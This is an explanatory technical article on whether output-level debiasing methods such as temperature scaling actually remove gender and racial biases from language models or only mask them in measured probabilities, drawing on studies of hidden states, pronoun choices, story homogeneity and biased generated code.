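# Whether output-level debiasing methods remove or only mask biases in language models

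## Where a biased association sits in a language model

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. They train on a very large body of human writing and absorb its associations, such as that of nurses with women and engineers with men, along with its grammar and facts. Developers have tried to reduce these biases in the training data, in the vectors inside the network, and in the network's output probabilities. Temperature scaling, label smoothing and confidence penalties are output-level methods that make the output probabilities less extreme, and less extreme probabilities often score as less biased. Whether the association is gone or only harder to measure depends on where in the network an association can be stored.

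### From a sentence to a probability

Given the prompt "The nurse said that", a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (here, one token per word). In current transformer models, an embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, and successive layers then rewrite these vectors (Veloso and Schütze, 2026, *GKnow*). Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. By the last layer, the hidden state at "that" holds the information used to predict the next word, including what attention has brought over from "nurse".

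The readout layer multiplies this final hidden state by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. The result is a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

A sampler draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and the process starts again.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, worked through this very prompt in their study of GPT-2 and its contemporaries. The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%. A convenient way to compare such pairs is the log-odds gap, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities in the same context $c$:

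$$\text{gap}(c) = \log\frac{p(\text{he}\mid c)}{p(\text{she}\mid c)} = z_{\text{he}} - z_{\text{she}} = (w_{\text{he}} - w_{\text{she}})\cdot h(c)$$

Here $h(c)$ is the final hidden state, and $w_{\text{he}}$ and $w_{\text{she}}$ are the readout rows for the two words. Some readouts also add a constant per word. The softmax denominator cancels, so the gap is a difference of logits. In natural logarithms, it is −1.98 for the nurse and +2.57 for the man.

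In the last form of the equation, the he/she gap depends on a single weighted combination of the hundreds or thousands of numbers in a hidden state. Gender information in other directions doesn't affect this gap, though it may well affect other words. Two models can therefore have the same gap but quite different hidden states.

A skewed association is a gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" that shifts with a context that should not matter, as when "engineer" is replaced by "nurse". A gap alone is not a bias, because a model should strongly favor "he" after "man". Many models also favor "he" whatever the occupation. In *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun, 2022), "he" was 2.6 times as likely as "she" after "The … said that", 1.5 times after "The … cried because" and 4.0 times after "The … drove because", averaged over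 a full list of professions.

Later training led OLMo 3 7B to write about women more often, but the occupational pattern remained. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four successive checkpoints of the model write stories about workers of unstated gender. After the last stage of training, the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those of the base model, an increase of about 1.1 in log-odds. The difference between "secretary" and "carpenter" was much larger, at about 7.2 in log-odds. The regression fits one common shift to all occupations, so it cannot show by itself that the differences between them stayed constant, but male-dominated occupations remained the least likely to be given a female character.

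### How a skew in the data becomes an association

Pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. For any one context, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If "she" followed "The nurse said that" seven times as often as "he", training would push the gap, log P("he") − log P("she"), towards −log 7, or about −1.95. Exact contexts rarely repeat, so the network generalises from all the sentences in which nurses and gendered words occur together.

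The sentences a model learns from are skewed by gender. For *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) sampled Dolma, the open corpus behind the first OLMo models, and counted gendered words alongside 220 occupations. Only 28 of the occupations leaned female. They then had OLMo 7B write about the same occupations. On a scale from 0 (an even split between men and women) to 0.5 (only one of the two), the average was 0.25 in the corpus and 0.35 in the base model's text, so the model amplified the skew in its training data. Word counts explain the effects of later training less well. Gadhia and colleagues found only 7.7% more female-coded than male-coded words in OLMo 3's instruction data, too small a difference to account for the jump in female characters.

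van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, followed the process from the start in a small LSTM, an older recurrent architecture, which they trained on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. After one pass through the data, a classifier could tell words like "son" from words like "daughter" by their embeddings with about 85% accuracy. After about four passes a single unit of the embedding did the job almost as well as the whole vector. Occupation words spread out along the gender axis as training went on, "nurse" (783 occurrences) sooner than "receptionist" (66).

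In transformers, the association is in place well before the model computes its output probabilities. Vig and colleagues intervened on single components of GPT-2 models and found that the neurons with the strongest effects were in the embeddings and the first layer, at the occupation word, while the attention heads with the strongest effects were in the middle layers. In the smallest standard GPT-2, intervening on ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested newer, instruction-tuned models. They took a subspace of the hidden state from one sentence, inserted it into another, and checked whether the predicted pronoun switched to the stereotype of the first sentence's occupation. In Llama-3.1-8B, this worked 74% of the time at layer 8 of 32. A method that changes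 only the output probabilities acts many layers after that point.

### What "bias in the model" can mean

People who call a model biased may be referring to any of three facts about it, and a debiasing method can change one without changing the others.

The weakest evidence of a biased association is that a model's hidden states encode gender at all, because the model needs gender information to resolve pronouns and to translate into German or Czech. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) contrasts "The king laughed because", where a model should expect "he", with "The salesperson laughed because", where it should have no strong expectation. A classifier that finds gender in the hidden states shows that the model has information it needs, but does not by itself show bias.

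A stronger claim is that the hidden states associate gender with words that do not imply it, such as professions. Limisiewicz and colleagues scored each profession from −1 (female) to 1 (male), separately for stereotype and for factual gender, and regressed the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" on the two scores. In Llama 3 8B the stereotype coefficient was 0.262, so going from a neutral to a fully male-stereotyped profession raised the difference by 26 percentage points. The factual coefficient was 0.333. Their editing method, designed to remove the stereotype and keep factual gender, lowered the stereotype coefficient to 0.140 but also lowered the factual one to 0.209.

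Removing a biased association typically damages related factual knowledge too. When Veloso and Schütze switched off the 50 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for stereotyped gender predictions, the probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 68% to 47%, and the probability of the correct answer for words like "woman" fell from 91% to 80%. Trinley and colleagues found a similar overlap between the subspace that links a technician to the pronoun a text has already given them and the one that links technicians to "he", which are largely the same. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) presents a projection of the last layer of Llama models that reduces the stereotype while keeping or even strengthening the use of factual gender, which two standard projections greatly reduced. The stereotype and the factual knowledge can therefore be separated to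 some extent, though less precise methods damage both.

The third possibility is that the bias lies in how the model uses the association between gender and occupation, when the readout turns it into a difference between logits. A model can hold the association without using it this way. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) describes such a case in models that take images. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, a female signal builds up in the early layers and disappears before the output. The readout can also change while the hidden states stay the same. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) froze RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, and trained only a classification layer on top of it to predict occupations from biographies. Training that layer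 on a gender-balanced sample lowered the measured bias, although the hidden states had not changed.

### Social bias, dataset bias and how to measure them

Social bias is a skewed association or unequal treatment involving groups of people. Some of the best evidence on hidden states concerns a different kind of bias, dataset bias, which is a shortcut in training data. The standard example is from natural language inference, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Crowd workers who wrote contradictions for the training sets often added a negation, and models learned to answer "contradiction" when the input contained words like "not" or "nobody". As in the nurse example, a cue that should not determine the answer shifts the log-odds between the candidate answers.

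Dataset bias and social bias differ in what counts as successful debiasing. Dataset bias can be checked against right answers, so a test set where the shortcut fails will expose it. For social bias, someone has to choose a norm, since van der Wal and colleagues describe bias as a systematic deviation from one. Vig and colleagues took equal probabilities for "he" and "she" as the norm, while Gadhia and colleagues compared their model with US labour statistics but added that the model was not meant to match them. Findings about one kind of bias also don't automatically apply to the other. Mendelson and Belinkov found that debiasing made dataset bias easier to extract, whereas Orgad and colleagues later found that some debiasing strategies made gender harder to extract from the hidden states and others made it easier.

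Intrinsic measures of bias examine a model's hidden states, and extrinsic measures examine its behaviour. An intrinsic measure alone proves little about harm, because a model may hold information that it never uses. Behaviour can mean either the probabilities a model assigns to words or the text a user reads, and *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that most evaluations of debiasing have relied on the probabilities. This is a serious problem for evaluating output-level methods, because a method can change the probabilities without changing the text. Suppose a method lowers the probability of "she" from 90% to 60% and raises that of "he" from 10% to 40%. A probability measure records a large improvement, but a system that always picks the most likely word writes "she" exactly as often as before. Recent systems still produce text with stereotyped pronouns. *Gender Inclusivity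 Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) tested 22 models and found that almost all of them overused "she" for female-typed jobs, and that "he" predominated for male-typed ones.

### Where the three methods come from

All three methods were first developed for purposes other than reducing bias. Thaler and colleagues credit temperature sampling to a 1985 paper by Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski on Boltzmann machines, an early type of neural network. Temperature scaling as a correction dates from 2017, when researchers found that modern classifiers were more confident than their accuracy warranted. Dividing all logits by one fitted number largely restored calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Label smoothing, which softens the all-or-nothing targets that a model trains on, came from image classification in the mid-2010s, where it was used to limit overfitting.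 Confidence penalties, which add a cost to the training loss when the output distribution is too peaked, became known as a general regulariser in 2017. Researchers later applied these methods to bias, on the idea that stereotypes and shortcuts tend to appear as overconfident predictions.

Adjusting the temperature after training leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model still computes the same hidden states for a given text, so methods of this kind cannot remove a biased association from them. During generation, sampling a different word changes the context and therefore the later hidden states, but the mapping from text to hidden states stays the same. Label smoothing and confidence penalties change the training loss, whose gradients reach every trainable layer. They can therefore change the hidden states, but only experiments can show whether they weaken the association between gender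 and occupation.

### Masking and removal

Masking means the bias shrinks in the measured outputs, but someone can still recover it from the model or bring it back. Removal means the bias no longer shows up in outputs, probes, retraining or indirect tests that were sensitive enough to detect it. Most real cases fall between the two, and four checks help show where each one falls.

1. Does the method preserve the ranking of the candidate words and the log-odds between them? If it halves every gap, the nurse's −1.98 becomes −0.99 and "she" is 2.7 times as likely as "he" instead of 7.2 times. "She" still comes first, the order of the occupations is intact, and doubling the gaps restores the original.
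2. Can a probe, a small classifier trained on frozen hidden states, recover the association? The probe has to look for the tie between gender and occupation, since any competent model carries gender as such.
3. Does the bias return when someone freezes the network and retrains the readout? Some return is to be expected if the retraining data are themselves skewed, as they were for Orgad and colleagues. The informative figure is how much comes back compared with a model that never went through debiasing.
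4. Does the bias appear under indirect questions? A model may answer that anyone can be a nurse and still make nearly every nurse in its stories a woman.

van der Wal and colleagues deleted the strongest gender direction from their LSTM's input embeddings. The female bias of words like "nurse" and "receptionist" in those embeddings dropped sharply, but the average male bias of words like "engineer" and "mechanic" rose. It took several more rounds of deletion for both biases to fall clearly, because the network had stored most of its information about male words outside the first direction. A test that measured only that direction would have missed this information.

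## What temperature scaling changes and what it leaves alone

Temperature scaling puts one number, the temperature $T$, between the readout layer and the softmax. It divides every logit by $T$:

$$p_T(v\mid c) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the model's probabilities are unchanged. Raising the temperature flattens them, and as $T$ grows the probability of each of the $K$ tokens approaches $1/K$. Lowering it toward 0 sharpens them until almost all the probability is on the top token. Temperature scaling is equivalent to dividing the readout matrix and any per-token constants by $T$ and leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

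### Fitted temperatures and chosen temperatures

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues introduced temperature scaling as a way to calibrate neural networks. They trained a classifier as usual, froze it, and searched for the single $T$ that gave the true labels of held-out examples the highest likelihood. For a 110-layer image classifier with 100 categories, this cut the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 16.5 to 1.3 percentage points. Mattei and Loureiro note in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) that the statistician D. R. Cox fitted the same parameter in 1958 to test whether yes-or-no predictions varied too much or too little.

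Temperature scaling fits $T$ only to correct the model's confidence. If "he" follows a certain prompt 88% of the time in the held-out text, and the model assigns it 88%, that prompt gives no reason to change $T$, however stereotyped the sentence is. If the model is underconfident, the fitted temperature is below 1, which widens the gap between the pronouns' probabilities. Fitted values above 1 are often modest. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) reports 1.9 and 1.4 for two image classifiers and 1.13 for a translation model. A temperature of 1.13 would change an 88-to-12 split between two pronouns only to 85 to 15.

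A person sets the sampling temperature by hand to make generated text more or less varied. Commercial services often restrict the choice. AWS's *Request and Response* page for Claude models gives a range from 0 to 1, so users can sharpen the probabilities but not flatten them. Some newer models no longer support the setting. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any value except the default, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for calling models from many providers, and a user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models* quotes an error message to the same effect. Only the developer can flatten the probabilities of models like these.

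### What happens to the log-odds gap

The log-odds gap is a difference of two logits, so dividing every logit by $T$ divides the gap by $T$ as well:

$$\text{gap}_T(c) = \frac{z_{\text{he}} - z_{\text{she}}}{T} = \frac{\text{gap}(c)}{T}$$

Since $T$ is positive, the gap keeps its sign, and a nonzero gap vanishes only as $T$ goes to infinity. The same holds for any two tokens, so the ranking of the whole vocabulary doesn't change. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) relies on this property to sharpen the probabilities without changing the correct token's rank.

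Dividing by the temperature also shrinks stereotypical and factual gaps by the same proportion. At $T = 2$, GPT-2's gap after "The man said that" halves from +2.57 to about +1.3, as does its gap for the nurse.

Anyone who knows $T$ can undo the change to a pair by multiplying its gap by $T$. They can also restore the full distribution from the probabilities alone, without the logits. Mattei and Loureiro show that temperature scaling amounts to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one, so raising the flattened probabilities to the power $T$ and rescaling again recovers the originals. Someone who does not know $T$ can still calculate every gap up to a common factor, which is enough to rank occupations from most male to most female.

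Mattei and Loureiro also prove two results that show how little temperature scaling disturbs a model. First, provided the model has a single most likely token, the temperature-scaled distribution is the closest to the original, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, of all distributions with the same entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are). Second, among corrections that replace the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$, for a fixed matrix $W$ and vector $b$, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes the top choice. A correction of this kind that can put "she" ahead of "he" must therefore treat tokens differently, for example by adding an offset to some of them. Platt scaling, an older calibration method for two classes, has such an offset, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case where it is zero.

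### A worked example

Suppose a model gives "he" a logit of 4, "she" a logit of 2, and each of 50,000 other tokens a logit of −10.

| Temperature | Log-odds gap | "He" to "she" | P("he") | P("she") | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 98 to 2 | 98.2% | 1.8% | almost 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 88 to 12 | 85.0% | 11.5% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 73 to 27 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 55 to 45 | 0.008% | 0.007% | 99.99% |

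At $T = 2$ the split between the pronouns is more even, but about 97% of all probability is on other words. There are 50,000 of these words, and each goes from being $e^{14}$ (1.2 million) times less likely than "he" at $T = 1$ to only $e^7$ (about 1,100) times less likely at $T = 2$.

How much the bias seems to improve depends on the score. The plain difference P("he") − P("she") falls by 98%, from 0.735 to 0.013, mostly because both pronouns become less likely. If an evaluator first rescales the two probabilities to sum to one, the difference falls by 39%, from 0.76 to 0.46. The log-odds gap falls by half. A score that counts how often the stereotyped word is the more likely of the two doesn't change.

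Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, is also unaffected. It picks "he" at every temperature in the table and produces identical text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that software usually treats a requested temperature of zero as an instruction to decode greedily, because the formula would divide by zero. Temperature also doesn't change a classifier's top label, so accuracy and any fairness measure computed from those labels stay the same. It can change decisions that depend on a confidence threshold. A system choosing only between the two pronouns, and acting only above 80% confidence, would act at $T = 1$, where "he" has 88%, but not at $T = 2$, where it has 73%.

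### Comparing and averaging across contexts

Temperature scaling preserves the ranking of tokens within one context, but it can change how probabilities rank across contexts, as *Reward-Weighted Sampling* (2025) shows for the top tokens of two different distributions. Suppose "she" has 60% after one occupation, with the other 40% spread evenly over 400 tokens, one of which is "he". After another occupation, "she" has 55% and "he" 45%. At $T = 2$, "she" falls to about 6% in the first context and 53% in the second, so ranking the occupations by the probability of "she" gives the opposite order. The log-odds of "he" against "she" go from −6.4 to −3.2 in the first context and from −0.2 to −0.1 in the second, so ranking the occupations by log-odds gives the same order as before.

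Mattei and Loureiro warn that flattening every individual prediction may not flatten the average over many inputs. For example, suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 66% for each of three occupations and 2% for a fourth, with "she" taking the rest. The average for "he" is 50%. At $T = 2$, the probabilities become 58% and 12.5%. Each is closer to 50% than before, but the average falls to 47%.

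### Top-p sampling and the limits on temperature

Sampling too many unlikely words, as in the worked example, is a familiar problem in text generation. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, blamed incoherent output on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together are drawn too often. They proposed top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling. At each step, the sampler keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero, and rescales the kept probabilities to sum to 1.

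With $p = 0.9$ and $T = 1$, top-p sampling keeps only "he" and "she" in the worked example. At $T = 2$, a sampler that applies the temperature first must also keep about 44,850 other tokens to reach 90%. Top-p sampling can also make a skew worse. With $p = 0.8$ and $T = 1$, "he" alone reaches the threshold, so "she" can never appear. The gap between the two words then can't be recovered from the truncated probabilities, although the model still computes the same logits.

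The tail limits how far anyone can raise the temperature. In *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using top-p sampling at $p = 0.9$. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 76% of the problems at $T = 1$, 47% at $T = 2$ and 2.5% at $T = 3$. It therefore lost more than a third of its correct answers at $T = 2$, which only halves the gaps between logits. Qwen3-4B-Instruct held up better, solving 92% at $T = 3$ and 56% at $T = 5$. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025) stopped their main experiments at $T = 1.9$, citing earlier findings that higher values tend to produce incoherent text.

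The Min-k method of Ding and colleagues avoids much of this problem by choosing which tokens to keep before it applies the temperature. It finds the steepest drop in the sorted logits, giving more weight to drops near the top, and discards every token below that drop. With this method, the Llama model still solved 75% of the problems at $T = 10$. In the worked example, Min-k keeps only "he" and "she", so $T = 10$ would give a 55 to 45 split between them.

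This is about the best case for temperature as a remedy for bias, but it has two weaknesses. First, if the logit of "she" were below about −0.7, the steepest weighted drop would come right after "he". Min-k would then discard "she" and no temperature could restore it, so the method would fail on the strongest stereotypes. Second, where Min-k keeps both pronouns, temperature weakens the preference for the factually correct pronoun along with the stereotype. After "The man said that", where GPT-2's gap is 2.57, "he" would get only 56% and "she" 44%.

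### Hidden states and longer texts

Temperature leaves the hidden states for a given prefix unchanged, so a probe that recovers the tie between "engineer" and "he" at $T = 1$ must recover it equally well at $T = 2$ or $T = 10$. No experiment is needed to show this, though small numerical differences can occur for reasons unrelated to temperature. Hydari and Iqbal note that a server may process the same prompt alongside different requests from one run to the next, which can shift the logits slightly. Using a temperature during training, however, affects the gradients and can change the weights.

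In longer generated texts, temperature can indirectly change later hidden states, because they depend on the words already sampled. Suppose a story about an engineer reaches its first pronoun with the logits of the worked example, and the sampler keeps only "he" and "she". Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the share of stories that continue with "she" from 12% to 27%. In those stories, the model's later hidden states and pronouns will usually reflect that the engineer is a woman.

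A single token can change the rest of an answer, not just a pronoun. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer questions and then resampled its answers from each token onward. In one case, the most likely final answer was the correct actress, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, when it changed to Mia Sara, which was wrong. Some of the tokens where they found such changes were punctuation marks. A higher temperature makes less likely continuations more common at every such token, including those unrelated to gender.

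Raising the temperature can therefore make whole texts less varied, as a toy model by Mattei and Loureiro shows. The model writes two tokens, each 0 or 1, and starts with 1 slightly more often than with 0. After a 1, the second token is close to a coin flip, and after a 0 it is almost always another 0. Over part of the temperature range, raising the temperature makes more texts start with 0, and those texts have only one likely ending. For the same reason, halving the gap at one pronoun does not necessarily halve the skew across a story, so the effect on long texts has to be measured.

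Researchers who compare hidden states across temperatures need to feed the model the same text each time. If they let the model generate its own text, a probe may give different results at $T = 1$ and $T = 2$ because the texts differ, even though the way the network represents engineers or nurses hasn't changed.

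## Experiments on temperature and social bias

The effect of temperature on a whole story or computer program is hard to predict from its effect on single words, so researchers have measured it. In most of their experiments, bias persisted across the whole range of temperatures. In a few, it changed a great deal, sometimes for the worse.

All the models in these experiments date from 2023 to 2025. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on newer models that no longer let users change the temperature.

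### Stories about pictured people

In *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4*, Lee (2025) studied homogeneity bias, the tendency to portray members of one group as more alike than members of another. Earlier work had found that ChatGPT wrote more uniform texts about women and racial minorities than about men and White Americans. A higher temperature makes text more varied, so it might seem an obvious way to reduce this bias.

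Lee showed GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts images, 60 computer-generated faces. Half were men and half were women, and each Black face had a White counterpart with similar features. The model wrote 50 short stories about each face at each of five temperatures from 0 to 2, the full range that OpenAI's interface allowed, for a total of 3,000 stories per temperature. A second model turned each story into a vector. Lee then calculated the similarity between the vectors of every pair of stories about the same group (Black men, Black women, White men or White women).

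| Temperature | Racial gap (Black minus White) | Gender gap (women minus men) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 0.052 | 0.47 |
| 2 | −0.057 | 0.26 |

The gaps are in standard deviations of the similarity scores at each temperature. A positive number means the stories about Black people, or women, were more alike. The gender gap grew until $T = 1.5$ and remained at $T = 2$. The racial gap shrank steadily, nearly vanished at $T = 1.5$ and reversed slightly at $T = 2$.

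Increased randomness does not seem to explain the drop in the racial gap. Lee also varied top-p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens, and found both gaps at every setting. The racial gap was smallest (0.085) at the strictest setting, 0.2, where the text is least random. It rose to 0.42 at a top-p of 0.8 and fell to 0.16 at 1.

### The reversal at the highest temperature

The reversal at $T = 2$ is weak evidence that the model had become fairer. Lee ran the default setting twice, once in the temperature experiment and once in the top-p experiment, and got racial gaps of 0.25 and 0.16. The difference of 0.09 between these runs is larger than the entire gap at $T = 1.5$ or $T = 2$. The published standard errors for the racial gap are only about 0.002, but they are probably far too small because the analysis adjusts only for which two faces each comparison involves. It otherwise treats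 more than a million pairs of stories as independent, even though they all come from the same 3,000 stories.

Degraded text could also explain the reversal. Stories about all four groups became less alike as the temperature rose to 1.5, as expected, but more alike again at 2. Many of the stories at $T = 2$ may have been partly gibberish, which the vector model could score as similar regardless of the face pictured. Ding and colleagues found that another model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, deteriorates at this temperature. The stories also depended less on the pictures at $T = 2$, where the pair of faces accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in similarity, compared with about 8% at $T = 1.5$.

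Lee reports no check of text quality, so degraded text is a likely but unconfirmed explanation. The stories cannot all have been noise, because a gender gap of 0.26 remained.

The smaller racial gap at $T = 1.5$ is harder to dismiss, because it was about a fifth of the gap at $T = 1$ and the stories were still becoming more varied. But the gender gap was largest at the same temperature. A developer who chose 1.5 to make stories about Black and White people equally varied would also have got the greatest difference between stories about women and men.

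### Whether the model is more certain about some groups

One possible cause of homogeneity bias is that a model's next-word probabilities are concentrated on fewer words when it writes about women or Black people, so it repeats itself more. *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (Lee and Jeon, 2025) tested this on six models, including GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model wrote 30-word stories from 200 prompts about each of the same four groups. At every position in a story, Lee and Jeon recorded the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens and calculated their entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability.

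Five of the six models wrote more uniform stories about women than about men, but none showed a significant gender difference in entropy, which measures a model's uncertainty. For race, DeepSeek-V3 was slightly more certain when writing about Black people and wrote more uniform stories about them. Chocolatine, an open model with 14 billion parameters, was less certain when writing about Black people and wrote more varied stories about them. Certainty may therefore contribute to the racial gap in these two models, but it does not explain the gender gap.

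The measurements rule out one cause, and Lee and Jeon suggest that the actual cause probably lies in the models' representations or training data, though they acknowledge that they did not identify the mechanism. Entropy depends on how spread out the probabilities are, not on which words receive them. Suppose a model writing about women always splits its probability evenly between "nurse" and "teacher", whatever the prompt. When it writes about men, it splits evenly between "pilot" and "chef" for one prompt and between "lawyer" and "farmer" for another. The entropy is the same in every case, but two stories about women, one from each prompt, have the same occupation half the time, while two such stories about men never do.

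In this example, the bias is visible in the output probabilities of the words themselves. Equal entropy doesn't show whether such a pattern arises in the hidden states or in the readout layer. To find out, researchers would have to examine the hidden states, which Lee and Jeon did not do.

Averaging over all tokens could also hide an important difference. GPT-4o mini's stories were about 42 tokens long. If its entropy differed by 0.5 between women and men at one decisive token, such as the character's occupation, the average would differ by only 0.012. That is about the size of the standard error, so the test would probably not detect it.

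Lee and Jeon also argue that their result explains why raising the temperature fails to reduce homogeneity bias. They did not vary the temperature themselves, and their explanation does not fit the earlier experiment well. They found no racial difference in entropy in GPT-4o mini, but in the earlier experiment, raising the temperature greatly reduced that model's racial gap. The two experiments used different prompts, one with pictures and the other with words such as "Black" and "White", so the comparison is only suggestive.

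### Choices between a few options

Theory is easiest to check when a model makes a single choice. *B-score* (Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o for a random digit from 0 to 9 in 1,000 separate conversations. At $T = 0$ it answered 7 every time. At $T = 1.5$ it answered 7 about 40% of the time, four times the 10% expected from a random choice. When asked to choose at random between Trump and Biden, it picked Biden almost every time at $T = 0$ and more than half the time at $T = 1.5$.

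GPT-4o answered 7 about 70% of the time at $T = 0.7$ and 40% of the time at $T = 1.5$, which is roughly what the formula for temperature scaling predicts. The formula gives a rate at $T = 1.5$ of about 32% if the other nine digits shared the remaining 30% equally at $T = 0.7$, and about 60% if a single digit had all of it.

Letting the model see its previous answers worked much better. When Vo and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a digit repeatedly within one conversation, the share of 7s fell to about 10%. The earlier answers change the context and therefore the hidden states, so, unlike temperature, they can change which digit is most likely. However, a preference for a digit is not a social stereotype, and the method worked less well on questions that asked for an opinion, where the share of GPT-4o's most common answer fell only from 89% to 68%.

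In *FAIRGAMER* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), models played video game characters who offer discounts, divide resources among a team, or decide whether to raid a rival. A fair model would make the same decisions whatever the other characters' race, age, nationality or occupation. Raising the temperature of DeepSeek-V3.2, the newest model in any of these temperature tests, from 0 to 1 improved its fairness score by at most about 5%, in the raiding game. Telling the model to disregard these traits helped more, raising its average score from 77.9 to 83.6 out of 100.

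Flatter probabilities could produce the small improvement in the raiding game without any change in the model's preferences. The score compares average decisions over ten attempts. At $T = 0$ all ten are usually identical, so a slight preference for raiding one group counts as much as a strong one. At higher temperatures the model sometimes makes the other choice, which moves the averages for different groups closer together.

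In one experiment, whether a higher temperature weakened gender stereotypes in a model's pronoun choices seemed to depend on context. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, sentences about people such as mechanics and customers, and had it fill in a missing pronoun with either a masculine or a feminine one. They compared how often it chose the feminine pronoun with people's ratings of how feminine each role is. The correlation with these ratings fell as the temperature rose from 0.3 to 0.7 when a sentence stood alone, but temperature had no consistent effect when another sentence containing a pronoun came first.

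Kumar and colleagues attribute the fall in correlation to more variable answers, and the mathematics supports this explanation. With only two possible answers, a higher temperature moves every probability toward 50% but keeps the prompts in the same order, from most masculine to most feminine. The correlation they used depends only on that order, so this change alone cannot lower it, but two features of the experiment could. First, they estimated each probability from several hundred sampled answers, and chance errors reorder prompts more easily when a higher temperature brings their probabilities closer together. Second, they combined answers from two versions of each prompt, one listing the masculine pronoun first and the other the feminine. Averaging the two versions can change the order of the prompts even though temperature preserves the order within each version.

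### Bias in generated programs

The largest effects of temperature appeared in computer code. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) had four older models write functions for 343 tasks, such as deciding who is suitable to be a journalist. They ran each function on imaginary people who differed in only one trait, such as gender, religion or age, and counted it as biased if the result changed. The table gives the percentage of working functions that showed at least one such bias, across five attempts at each task.

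| Model | $T = 0.2$ | $T = 0.4$ | $T = 0.6$ | $T = 0.8$ | $T = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 70B | 65.19 | 62.62 | 56.44 | 45.95 | 28.50 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.12 | 67.66 | 64.43 | 60.29 | 60.58 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 38.60 | 41.19 | 42.69 | 44.43 | 36.65 |
| codechat-bison | 19.36 | 21.81 | 28.10 | 35.45 | 40.06 |

Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 more than halved the share of biased programs from CodeLlama and doubled it for Google's codechat-bison. Rabbi and colleagues used t-tests to compare each lower temperature with $T = 1$. The difference was significant at all four lower temperatures for CodeLlama, at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for codechat-bison, and at 0.2 and 0.4 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For Claude 3 Haiku, it was significant at 0.6 and 0.8 but not at 0.2 or 0.4. There were 128 comparisons, counting the separate tests for each trait, so about six would be significant by chance.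 Chance is unlikely to explain the changes in CodeLlama and codechat-bison, because they are large and steady.

These opposite results would make sense if a higher temperature only makes a model generate less likely programs more often. If the most likely program checks a person's gender, more randomness produces more programs that don't, and the reverse happens if the most likely program ignores gender. This could be why CodeLlama's high rate fell while codechat-bison's low rate rose. The direction can also differ between traits in one model. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced fewer biased programs overall at $T = 1$ than at $T = 0.2$, but the share with a gender bias rose from 15% to 21%.

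A lower rate of bias does not necessarily mean better code. A function that approves everybody counts as unbiased even if it is useless. At every setting, more than 95% of the programs ran, but this does not show that they worked correctly.

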